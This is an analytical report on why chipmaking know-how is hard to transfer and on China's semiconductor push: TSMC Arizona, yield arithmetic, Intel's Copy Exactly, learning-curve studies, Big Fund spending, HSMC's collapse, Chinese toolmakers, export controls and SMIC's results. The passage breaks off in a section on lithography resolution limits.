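TSMC began work on a third Arizona fab in spring 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025) and on a fifth on 4 December 2026. Its planned investment in the state grew from $12 billion to $265 billion, mostly because it added more fabs to the plan. It started early construction of its first packaging plant there only in 2026. When Nvidia showed its first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. So even with the owner's help, six years were not enough to move the whole process, from wafer to finished AI chip, to Arizona.

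### Where the time went

The dates mostly support the view that permits, labour disputes and construction caused the delays at TSMC's Arizona fab. People often cite the fab as evidence that chipmaking know-how is slow to move, as Grunewald and Phenicie did in 2023, before it had made a chip. Construction began about 11 months after the announcement. Building the fab and installing its first machines took three years. Getting from trial wafers to volume production took six to eight months, only two or three times as long as processing a single batch of wafers.

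TSMC's Arizona fab took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction to production, much longer than in Taiwan. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says it took nearly five years from groundbreaking, compared with about two in Taiwan, but the five-year figure fits only if the count starts at the announcement. TechPowerUp blames labour issues, rising costs and cultural differences. C.C. Wei, who now heads TSMC, said in January 2025 that every step of construction had needed a permit and that work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Where Arizona had no suitable rules, TSMC paid experts to help write them, which resulted in about 18,000 rules and cost $35 million.

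Some of the construction delay came from a shortage of people who knew how to build fabs. Taiwan has contractors who have built one fab after another and know how to run thousands of metres of ultra-clean pipe and connect hundreds of machines without contaminating them. Arizona had too few such people, even though Intel had made chips there for decades. By contrast, about a thousand people quickly brought the knowledge of how to run N4 from Taiwan to Arizona.

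The Arizona fab is therefore weak evidence that know-how moves slowly. It is fairly strong evidence that moving it fast takes experienced staff, machines they already know, and a process that already works, all of which TSMC supplied. A Chinese foundry trying to match N4 gets none of these from TSMC.

### Why a written recipe is not enough

Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the chip, the share of good chips is

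0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So a factory that almost never makes a mistake at any given step still throws away 63% of its output. To reach a 90% yield, it has to raise the average step's success rate to about 99.99%. Perfecting one step adds only 0.04 percentage points to the yield, so no single discovery will fix a poor process.

The same calculation shows how much an incomplete recipe lowers yield. A follower might match the original fab on 950 of the steps, at 99.99% each, but have to guess at the other 50 and get each right 98% of the time. Its yield would be 0.9999^950 × 0.98^50, or about 33%, compared with 90% for the original fab. Lacking the instructions for 5% of the steps would reduce its output of good chips by almost two thirds.

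In real production, engineers can fix some mistakes, such as a badly printed coating, which they can strip off and print again before etching. But the steps also interact. A film that is slightly too thick and a later etch that is slightly too short can each be within limits but together leave a transistor that does not switch. A thousand steps make almost 500,000 pairs, and nobody can test them all. By the time electrical tests reveal the fault, many other wafers have gone through the same steps.

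The sociologist Harry Collins found a much simpler case of the same problem in the early 1970s. He studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that physicists had described thoroughly in their journals. Nobody could make the laser work from the papers alone, and those who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had one. One hidden difficulty was the length of the lead to the upper electrode. A builder following the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to fire. In *Tacit knowledge*, Fullick quotes a summary of Collins's result from the *Guardian* and applies it to moving chip production out of Taiwan.

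The people with working lasers had kept their wires short without knowing that this was important, so they had no reason to write it down. A visitor who copied their layout copied the short wires too. Much of the know-how in a fab is probably like this, which would explain why sending people works better than sending documents, and why a thief who gets the documents may still fail.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a study of military technology, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue more broadly that as weapons gained more parts, the number of ways those parts could interfere with one another grew much faster, and so did the experience needed to make them work together. Imperial Germany matched Britain's new type of battleship within a few years of its 1906 launch. A century later China had far better means of spying, but Gilli and Gilli judged that its J-20 fighter still fell short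 of the American F-22, especially in its engines. Their evidence on the aircraft comes from public estimates of secret machines, and they studied very few cases. But the mechanism applies well to chips, where each new generation has tended to add manufacturing steps.

### How a fab raises its yield

Engineers start looking for the cause of a flaw by taking measurements. Inspection machines detect particles and measure film thickness and how well each layer lines up with those beneath it. Small test circuits, often placed in the gaps between dies, show whether a group of steps has worked. Final electrical tests map the dead dies on each wafer. A ring of failures near the edge may point to uneven etching or polishing, while a thin curved line may point to a scratch.

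The engineers then compare the histories of good and bad wafers. If most of the bad ones went through the same chamber of the same machine, they suspect that chamber. To test this, they split a batch, change a setting for half of it, and wait for the results. They can shorten the wait by sending test wafers through only part of the route, but a change that affects the whole transistor has to be tested on the full route. When a change works, they make it standard and watch for drift. A large fab runs many such investigations at once.

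This work greatly affects cost. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) notes that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output may be useless, and that experience can bring this below 10%. It also cites an estimate that yield problems accounted for about 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that yields rose because of deliberate work by engineers, not from output alone, and that a new process disrupted learning on older ones by taking engineers away. This constrains TSMC because each new fab needs some of the same experienced people, and according to Zhang the company has almost 25 construction projects under way around the world.

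AI might speed up this learning, and chipmakers already use it to sort images of defects and predict measurements. But they rarely publish how much sooner it gets a process to a given yield. One of the few public measurements, which predates today's models, comes from a contest that the toolmaker Lam Research reported in *Nature* in 2023. Engineers and algorithms used a simulator to look for good settings for etching a deep, narrow hole. When an expert did the rough tuning and an algorithm finished, they reached the target for about half what it cost the best engineer working alone. Algorithms that started from nothing usually did worse than that engineer.

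That was one simulated step, and a fab has to get about a thousand real steps to work together. Using AI to analyze the data faster saves days, but the wafers for each trial still take months to make. AI could save most of a year if it found the right setting in two trials instead of six.

### "Copy Exactly"

Intel had trouble moving know-how internally. In *Copy Exactly*, Craig Barrett (2009), who ran Intel's manufacturing and later the whole company, recalls that in the 1980s Intel was good at inventing chips but poor at making them, and that Japanese competitors were beating it badly. He took planeloads of executives to tour Japanese factories. After two years they concluded that the Japanese firms had no secret and were applying ordinary engineering and statistical discipline very thoroughly. Intel trained its staff to do the same.

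Intel's own factories did not match one another, and each was in effect relearning the same lessons. Six plants nominally ran the same technology but used different machines and recipes, and Barrett says it was "next to impossible" to move a product between them. In one generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original line's yield.

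Barrett responded by requiring every plant to copy the original down to the smallest detail, including the machines, their settings, the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Intel's engineers had found that air pressure and the temperature of the rinse water affected the chips, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had ruined the process. They could not list everything that mattered, so they copied everything, as Collins's laser builders had done without meaning to.

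Intel checked each copy at four levels. Engineers compared the physical inputs, such as gas flows and temperatures, then the result of each step, then the test circuits, and finally the finished chips. If something differed, they had to find the cause and were forbidden to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that could upset something they were not measuring. Engineers could still propose improvements, but all the plants had to adopt any change together.

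On the next generation to use the method, two new factories matched the original line's yield from the start, and all three then improved together. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers only had to check the few places where the copy was not exact. Within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe. Intel estimated that the search would otherwise have taken many weeks.

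*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* supports the approach with data from the wider industry. Companies lost some knowledge when they moved a process away from where they had developed it. They did better when the receiving factory was nearby and had the same equipment. Irwin and Klenow quote IBM engineers who regularly compared the causes of failure at plants in Germany and Vermont and raised yields at both.

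An outsider cannot use Copy Exactly, because it requires free access to the original fab. Export controls make copying even harder, because a Chinese fab that cannot buy the same lithography machine as TSMC has to change the steps around it and find its own settings, even if it knows TSMC's.

### How much a follower learns from others

Economists measure this kind of learning by looking at how costs fall as output accumulates. The usual formula is

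cost = a × E^(−b)

where E is experience, a is the cost when E equals 1, and b shows how strongly experience reduces cost. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. To allow for what firms learn from one another, economists count part of other firms' output as experience:

E = own output + s × other firms' output

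Irwin and Klenow estimated these quantities for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992, using quarterly shipments by each firm. The learning rate averaged 20%. A firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, so s was about one third. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from other domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than other firms, although many people at the time believed they did.

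*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses 17,089 survey responses from wafer buyers to study foundries that mostly made logic chips between 2004 and 2019. It estimates a learning rate of 22%, close to the older figure, but finds that a foundry learned only 0.14 times as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own.

Suppose a leading firm has made a million wafers on some process, a newcomer has made none, and only experience affects costs. With Irwin and Klenow's figures, the newcomer starts as if it had already made 333,000 wafers, and its costs are about 1.4 times the leader's. With the figures of Goldberg and colleagues, it starts as if it had made 140,000, and its costs are about twice the leader's. If the newcomer learned nothing from others, its costs after its first thousand wafers would still be 12 times the leader's.

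A follower learns little from each wafer made abroad, but the rest of the world has made so many that the combined knowledge is worth a great deal. Goldberg and colleagues think this knowledge may travel through toolmakers such as ASML, through customers who deal with several foundries, and through licences, joint research and hiring. All of these depend on companies or people choosing to cooperate, and governments can block many of them. In their historical survey, they found no chip industry outside the United States that had developed without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of South Korea and Taiwan, which had better access to foreign technology as American allies.

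Both studies infer learning from prices, which is a weakness. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall over time as well as with output, the average learning rate dropped only to 18%, but for two of the generations it fell to 1% and 7%. Goldberg and colleagues infer learning from abroad mainly because followers such as China enter at lower prices than the pioneers did. They cannot rule out that China subsidised its first years of production, though followers in other countries show the same pattern. When they did not allow for spillovers, their estimated learning rate was only 4.5%. The exact split between the learning a firm keeps and the learning others pick up is therefore uncertain.

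The studies also differ on whether experience with one generation helps with the next, which matters a lot for a latecomer. Irwin and Klenow found a useful effect in only two of the seven DRAM generations, and note that seven firms without experience of the previous generation successfully entered the market for one new chip. Goldberg and colleagues found that, for learning a given process, a wafer made on a foundry's other processes counted about 18% as much as one made on that process. If that is right, TSMC carries part of its lead into every new process. The findings may differ because memory is more standardised than logic, or because the two sets of data are decades apart.

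### Intel at 10 nm and Samsung at 3 nm

Intel and Samsung had about as much money, experience and access to equipment as TSMC, but both have fallen behind it. Intel planned to bring its 10 nm process into volume production around 2016 but did not do so until 2019, after shipping a small number of processors in 2018. Intel has said it was too ambitious. It tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, and it relied on heavy multi-patterning because EUV machines were not yet ready for volume production. It also changed the metal in some of the wiring and the position of some electrical contacts. With so many changes at once, engineers had trouble telling which one was causing a fault.

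Intel also had trouble with its next process, which it then called 7 nm, even though it used EUV machines. In July 2020 the company said that yields were about a year behind its target because of a defect it had since identified. Copy Exactly did not help with either process, because the method reproduces a process that already works and Intel had not yet got either one working.

Samsung announced the first 3 nm production in June 2022, six months ahead of TSMC. It had already used EUV for several years. Its 3 nm process used a new transistor in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. TSMC kept its older design until 2 nm. Korean newspapers reported early Samsung yields of 10 to 20%. Samsung does not publish its yields, but the chips in its own phones gave some indication of them. The Galaxy S25 phones of early 2025 all used a Qualcomm processor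 made by TSMC, and Samsung's 3 nm phone chip appeared only that summer, in a folding model.

These failures show that buying the best machines does not guarantee a good yield. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to copy a leader, because Intel and Samsung were trying designs that nobody had yet made in volume, while a follower knows that the leader's choices can work. But both companies also began with decades of experience that a newer foundry lacks.

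Neither company could ask TSMC how it had solved its problems, but a chipmaker in that position can still hire people who know. In China, SMIC recruited engineers from TSMC, and CXMT hired memory engineers from South Korea and Taiwan.

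## The Big Fund: what China has spent and what the money bought

The newest fabs can cost more than $30 billion, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a report from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF. Since 2014 the Chinese state has covered a large part of the industry's costs, mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. (An integrated circuit is a chip.) The spending has helped give China about half the world's capacity for older kinds of chip and competitive suppliers of some chipmaking tools. It has helped much less with the most advanced chips, and a shortage of money does not seem to be the main reason.

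### How the fund works

The Big Fund is an investment company owned by other parts of the state. TechNode (2024) counts 19 shareholders in its third round. The Ministry of Finance holds 17.4% (60 billion yuan) and the investment arm of China Development Bank holds 10.5% (36 billion yuan). The six largest state banks together pledged about a third of the total, according to their own disclosures, which The Standard reported. Most of the rest comes from state enterprises and investment firms linked to local governments. The banks said they expected to take as long as ten years to pay their shares, so the headline figure includes money that had been pledged but not yet paid.

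The fund mostly buys minority stakes in chip companies or individual fabs. In 2020, for example, it put $1.5 billion into the Shanghai subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production lines, and a Shanghai city fund added $750 million. SMIC's stake in the subsidiary fell from 50.1% to 38.5%, but SMIC continued to run the fab while other investors paid most of the cost. The fund can later sell its stake and invest the proceeds elsewhere. In December 2025 SMIC agreed to buy the 49% of its Beijing subsidiary that it didn't own, paying with new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, and the Big Fund was the largest seller.

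A stake from the fund also encourages others to invest. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, says the fund aims to use government money to attract private capital.

The Big Fund's three rounds were worth 138.7 billion, 204.1 billion and 344 billion yuan (Fortune, 2024). TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes how their targets changed. The first round, in 2014, backed 23 companies, including SMIC, the smaller foundry Hua Hong, the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura. The second, in 2019, still spent the most on fabs but focused more on their suppliers than the first had, because the United States had begun to restrict Chinese firms. The third, in 2024, has shifted away from fabs for older chips and towards packaging, chipmaking equipment, materials and AI processors.

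The third round's disclosed deals are small so far. TrendForce mentions 450 million yuan for a firm that makes machines for bonding stacked memory dies, and 300 million for a company that owns designs for automotive chips. A hundred deals of that size would use only about a tenth of the round's 344 billion yuan.

### Tax relief, cheap loans and local money

Since 2020 the central government has exempted fabs with 28 nm or finer processes from corporate income tax for up to ten years. Local governments add land, grants and equity. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Below-market loans are harder to detect, but a 2019 OECD study of 21 large chip firms found that almost all the below-market lending it could identify had gone to Chinese companies.

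Provinces and cities also run their own funds. Shanghai has enlarged its third chip fund elevenfold to 6 billion yuan, according to DQIndia's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. State-owned companies have started funds too, at Beijing's urging. Feng (2026) reports in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that the insurer China Life is setting up a $737 million fund. A group of chip companies has started another worth 3.91 billion yuan, according to Cao's *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (2026).

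News agencies have twice reported much larger packages that Beijing has not announced. In 2022 Reuters reported a plan for more than 1 trillion yuan over five years, mainly in subsidies and tax credits (carried in The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*). In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering a package of 200 to 500 billion yuan (cited in Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives*, 2025). The government did publish a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing in September 2026, which makes chips the top priority for basic industrial strength, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

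### What China has announced and what it has spent

Adding all these figures would count some of the money several times. Shanghai Guosheng, a city-owned investment group, is a shareholder in the Big Fund's third round, so its contribution counts as both local support and Big Fund capital. If the fund invests in a Shanghai fab, the same money may appear again in the fab's announced budget. The table converts yuan at the 2024 exchange rate, except for the two reported packages, which keep their original dollar figures.

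| Money | Announced or reported | Spent | Add to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first round (2014) | 138.7bn yuan ($19bn) | almost all | yes |
| Big Fund, second round (2019) | 204.1bn yuan ($28bn) | probably most | yes |
| Big Fund, third round (2024) | 344bn yuan ($47.5bn) | disclosed deals are a small part | yes, as a pledge |
| Bank and other finance for chip firms up to 2019 | no target | over 500bn yuan ($69bn), an estimate | no: includes ordinary loans and probably overlaps with the first round |
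| Shanghai's third chip fund | 6bn yuan ($0.8bn) | unknown | no: may overlap with Big Fund projects |
| Package reported in 2022 | over 1tn yuan ($143bn) | none confirmed | no |
| Package reported in December 2025 | 200–500bn yuan ($28–70bn) | none confirmed | no |
| All public money since 2014 | $150bn goal | about $150bn, an estimate | no: includes the Big Fund |

The Big Fund's three rounds total 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion. The estimate for bank and other finance comes from a Chinese brokerage cited in the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*.

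The $150 billion figure for all public money is somewhat doubtful. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives it as an estimate of what China has put in so far, but ITIF gives the same number as the investment goal in China's 2014 chip strategy. China may have spent what it planned to, or people may have repeated the goal until it was mistaken for an estimate of spending.

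### Is China short of money?

The Big Fund's third round is about as large as the American or European chip programme, and it came on top of two earlier rounds. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and equipping fabs. The European Union's programme aims for €43 billion in public and private investment. South Korea announced 33 trillion won (about $23 billion) in 2025, most of it in loans. Bork makes the same comparison in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*.

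These sums are not quite alike, because an American grant is a gift, while the Big Fund gets shares that it can sell, sometimes at a profit. The CHIPS Act also created a 25% tax credit with no fixed ceiling, which would be worth $25 billion on $100 billion of eligible investment.

China's spending looks smaller next to TSMC's. Zhang reports that TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, so all three rounds of the Big Fund would cover about 18 months of its spending at that rate. Samsung invested about $34 billion in its chip business in 2024, and SMIC invested about $8 billion in 2025.

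TSMC spent $13.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高* (2026). SMIC spent $1.09 billion, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SMIC also put $1.31 billion into associated companies that it did not name. Even if all of that went into fabs, TSMC spent almost six times as much as SMIC. TSMC can afford to because its net profit for the quarter was about $24 billion, half of what the Big Fund's third round will pay out over many years.

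But a lack of cash does not appear to be holding SMIC back. At the end of September 2026 it had $13.4 billion in cash and deposits against $14.9 billion of debt, and its net debt was only 3.9% of its equity. Chinese chipmakers as a whole bought almost $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers combined. CSIS's *True Impact* recounts that in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably slow their purchases because they had bought tools faster than they could absorb them.

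So an advanced Chinese fab is probably limited more by what it is allowed to buy, and what its staff can do with it, than by money. Money becomes the main limit if the goal is to make everything at home. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, cited by ITIF, thinks true self-sufficiency would take at least another $1 trillion.

### HSMC: a fab that never made a chip

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, set out in 2017 to build one of China's most advanced fabs from scratch. It planned to make logic chips at 14 nm and then at 7 nm, when even SMIC had not yet brought 14 nm into volume production. The government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, founded the company together with a Beijing firm registered by Cao Shan. Cao promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of the shares, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*, but his firm never paid. Caixin (2021) found little public information about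 him or his partner, Li Xueyan, and people in the industry hardly knew them.

Local officials had been looking for a way to become leaders in chips, the South China Morning Post explains, and Cao offered them one. HSMC gained real expertise in 2019 when it hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had once led research and development at TSMC, and other engineers from Taiwan joined him. That December it held a ceremony to welcome a DUV lithography machine from ASML. The local government said HSMC had the most advanced equipment ever imported into China, but Caixin's *Wuhan's Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn't as Special* (2020) disputed this.

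A month after the ceremony, HSMC mortgaged the machine to a local bank for 580 million yuan. The mortgage record described it as "brand new. Not yet used", according to ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*. Construction had already stopped. In September, TechNode (2020) reported that none of the buildings were complete.

In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project was short of funds and might collapse. It said HSMC could not bring in the Big Fund because it lacked land documents needed for central approval. Chiang had tried to resign in June, but ChinaTalk reports that Li threatened to sue him and blame him for all of HSMC's failures. He left anyway in July and called the experience "a nightmare". The district took control of the company in November. Choi's *"Everyone Resign"* reports that early in 2021 HSMC asked its 240 remaining employees to resign.

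Wuhan officials reported that 15.3 billion yuan had been invested in HSMC by the end of 2019, though this may include bills the company never paid. Many accounts give the cost of its failure as 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), but that was the planned total.

HSMC's collapse shows how easily officials who cannot judge a chip project can fund a bad one. A lender with experience of the industry would have asked how a company with 2 billion yuan of registered capital, most of it unpaid, was going to build a 128 billion yuan fab. The case is often cited to show that money cannot buy know-how, but it is weak evidence for that. HSMC had hired some experienced engineers and collapsed before they could process a wafer, so nobody knows whether they could have made 7 nm chips.

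### Tsinghua Unigroup and the corruption cases

In the same week that Dongxihu took over HSMC, the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond, as Fortune (2020) reported. Unigroup owed around 200 billion yuan in all. Its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, had borrowed heavily to buy companies and start fabs, and in 2015 had proposed buying the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion.

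Unlike HSMC, Unigroup owned working businesses, including YMTC, which made flash memory, the kind that keeps data when the power is off. YMTC had an established engineering team, and it kept making chips through Unigroup's bankruptcy and after state-backed investors took over Unigroup in 2022. This suggests that Unigroup's problems came from how it borrowed and who checked its plans.

China's anti-corruption agency then turned to the Big Fund. In July 2022 it announced inquiries into Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and Lu Jun, who had headed the firm that managed its investments. In 2025 a court found that Zhao had taken state assets worth 470 million yuan and caused other losses of 890 million yuan. It gave him a suspended death sentence, which usually becomes life in prison.

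The crimes were large, but the sums involved were small beside the 687 billion yuan in the Big Fund, and Zhao's offences concerned Unigroup's assets. The cases are better evidence of weak oversight than of where most of the money went. Honest but poor investments may have wasted more. Beijing responded by changing the fund's managers and raising a third round larger than the first two combined.

### Where the money worked

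China's clearest success is in mature chips, those made at 28 nm or older nodes, which cars, appliances and industrial machines use in huge numbers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive* reports that China's capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half the world total. This growth shows that subsidised Chinese companies could master these processes when they could buy the machines, though it doesn't show that every new fab was a good investment.

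China still missed its overall target. In 2015 the government aimed for domestic production to meet 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025, but the actual figure was about 30%.

Some Chinese toolmakers have also grown quickly, including Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), which make machines for etching and deposition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has measured Chinese firms' shares of world sales. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), from the brokerage Bernstein, measures their shares of sales within China.

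| Type of tool | Chinese firms' share of world sales, 2024 | Their share of sales in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | 31% |
| Deposition | 7% | 27% |
| Lithography | at most 4% | low single digits |

In 2019 Chinese firms had only about 2% of the world market in each of the first two categories. Naura and AMEC now account for almost all sales of Chinese-made equipment for dry etching, which removes material with gas instead of liquid. Naura also accounts for about two thirds of sales of Chinese-made deposition equipment.

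Three estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for all chipmaking tools combined show it rising, but they vary a lot. Lin and colleagues put the share at 21% in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 23.2%, up from 8% in 2021. China's industry association reported 35%, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). The association probably counts differently, and it may have an incentive to report a figure above the government's 30% target.

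### Why etching tools came before lithography

An etching machine is a vacuum chamber in which electric power turns gas into a plasma, a mixture of charged and reactive particles that eats away exposed material. The machine treats the whole wafer at once and follows a pattern the lithography machine has already printed, so it needs no precision lens and does not have to place lines to within a nanometre. Most deposition machines are similar chambers. Building a good one is hard because the result has to be the same across the wafer and from one wafer to the next. But engineers can achieve this by adjusting gases, pressure, power and temperature over many trials.

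A new maker of etching machines can also start small. A fab has dozens of etching steps, some easy and some extremely delicate, so it can use a Chinese machine for an easy step and keep American or Japanese machines for the rest. A new maker of lithography machines has few such opportunities, because the light source, lenses and moving stage all have to be excellent at the same time, or the layers won't line up.

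Chinese toolmakers also had a lot of help from abroad. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, had worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials before he returned to China in 2004 with a group of colleagues. AMEC later sold etchers to TSMC, so it could learn from the most demanding customer in the industry. In 2016 a Beijing state investor bought Mattson, an American company that is now the largest seller of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover coating from wafers. Naura could build on its solar-cell machines, which are similar to chipmaking machines but less sophisticated. By 2015 AMEC's etchers were good enough that the United States dropped an old export control on such machines, since China could already make its own.

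Chinese firms have had less success with the most difficult processes. They had less than 1% of the world market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. Lam Research's sales in China rose by 36% in 2025, which Lin and colleagues attribute mainly to orders from advanced logic fabs. These fabs can still legally buy most foreign dry etchers, and many evidently still chose Lam for their hardest work.

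### The rule on Chinese equipment

Beijing has begun to limit that choice. Chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a fab must show that at least half of the new equipment will be Chinese, according to three people cited in a December 2025 Reuters report carried by GDN Online. The government has not published the rule. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, and one source said officials would like the share to be well above 50%, and eventually 100%. They are more lenient with advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers cannot yet provide all the equipment those lines need.

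A guaranteed order gives a toolmaker more than revenue, because it lets the toolmaker find the many faults that appear only after a machine has processed thousands of production wafers. A fab with a reliable foreign machine has no reason to risk its wafers on a rival's prototype. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC used to prefer American tools and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". By late 2025, Naura had already introduced its etchers at 14 nm and was testing them on SMIC's 7 nm line. It had also developed replacements for worn wafer-holding parts in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service.

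A rule that makes fabs buy a worse machine can lower their yield, at least until the supplier improves the machine. Officials are lenient with advanced lines, which suggests that they know this.

### Do export controls speed up Chinese suppliers?

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive* argues that export controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy Chinese chips and tools, by making foreign supplies unreliable. The government had pressed them to buy domestic for decades, with poor results. Chinese firms' share of the country's tool market was 10 to 15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Tech Policy Press makes a similar case about AI chips, where Huawei gained customers who could no longer count on American suppliers.

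Part of that jump in tools may come from mixing sources, because the later figures match those of the Chinese industry association, which are well above other estimates. Bernstein's numbers rise from about 15% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, without a surge when the controls began.

CSIS's own earlier study, *True Impact*, concludes instead that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. By 2015, three years before the US government cut off the telecoms company ZTE and alarmed the rest of Chinese industry, China had set targets for replacing foreign tools, including a domestic EUV machine before 2030. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers was already growing very rapidly before the controls of 2022, and its growth slowed a little afterwards. China also came to dominate solar cells and electric cars without the spur of export controls. In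 chips, its progress has depended more on how complex each product is than on how strictly the United States controls it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours controls, also stresses that the drive for self-sufficiency came first. Asia Society argued similarly in 2026, adding that the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior products at a critical time.

The controls also take away foreign help. Until October 2022, American firms could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers, and foreign suppliers sometimes did contract research for Chinese fabs. Losing this help makes it harder for Chinese toolmakers to build good machines, even when many customers want them.

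YMTC's behaviour shows how fear of controls could matter more than the controls themselves. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its production, though no significant controls yet applied to it. But fabs that want to avoid American tools can buy Japanese ones instead of Chinese ones. From 2018 to 2024 the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron's revenue in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 15% for Lam and 12% for Applied Materials, which are both American. Much of the business that the American firms missed seems to have gone to Japan.

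On balance, the controls have probably sped up the switch to Chinese tools in categories such as etching, where local firms already had a usable product and mostly lacked customers willing to try it. They have done less where no Chinese product existed. For example, the ban on EUV exports leaves that market open to Chinese suppliers, but none has yet sold a machine. Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring back foreign toolmakers' old customers, because Beijing's 50% rule also covers tools that foreign companies are still free to sell.

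### SMIC's record quarter

SMIC's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how strong domestic demand has become. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, up 34% from a year earlier, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of it. The fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity, and operating profit doubled to $710 million. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who sees the results as a sign that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones faster, and who thinks the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide".

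The accounts support the first half of that claim better than the second. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the unexpected growth came from power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. AI servers need all of these, but a fab can make them on mature processes. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned an average of about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer, or roughly $2,270 for the area of a modern 12-inch wafer. Press reports put the price of a TSMC 3 nm wafer at around $20,000. TSMC gets 79% of its wafer revenue from 7 nm and finer processes, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the same quarter, compared with 29.9% for SMIC.

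A company with a low average price could still have a small but important business in advanced chips. SMIC no longer breaks down its sales by process node, so its accounts do not show how many such chips it makes or how many wafers it has to throw away to make them.

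## Lithography machines: ASML's lead and China's prototypes

SMIC prints its most advanced chips on lithography machines from ASML, and no Chinese company yet sells a reliable replacement. By late 2026 China had a prototype EUV machine that generated light but had not made working chips. It had also begun making its first immersion DUV machines, which were still in testing. ASML needed about 12 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to volume production, and spent most of that time making the machines fast and dependable enough to pay for themselves.

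A lithography machine is a very precise projector. It shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses or mirrors project a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer.

### The limit on fine lines

The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives in essentially this form:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

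In a row of evenly spaced lines, the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, or about the width of one line. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the lighting and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and cannot go below 0.25.

That floor comes from diffraction. A mask with closely spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and finer lines spread the beams further apart. The optics have to collect at least two beams, because the lines on the wafer form where beams overlap and interfere. Below 0.25 only one beam can get through, and the wafer receives even light with no lines.

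Immersion DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, an NA above 1 was impossible without the water, and with it the best machines reach 1.35, using optics more than 1.2 metres tall that weigh over a ton. At the theoretical floor, the formula gives

0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm

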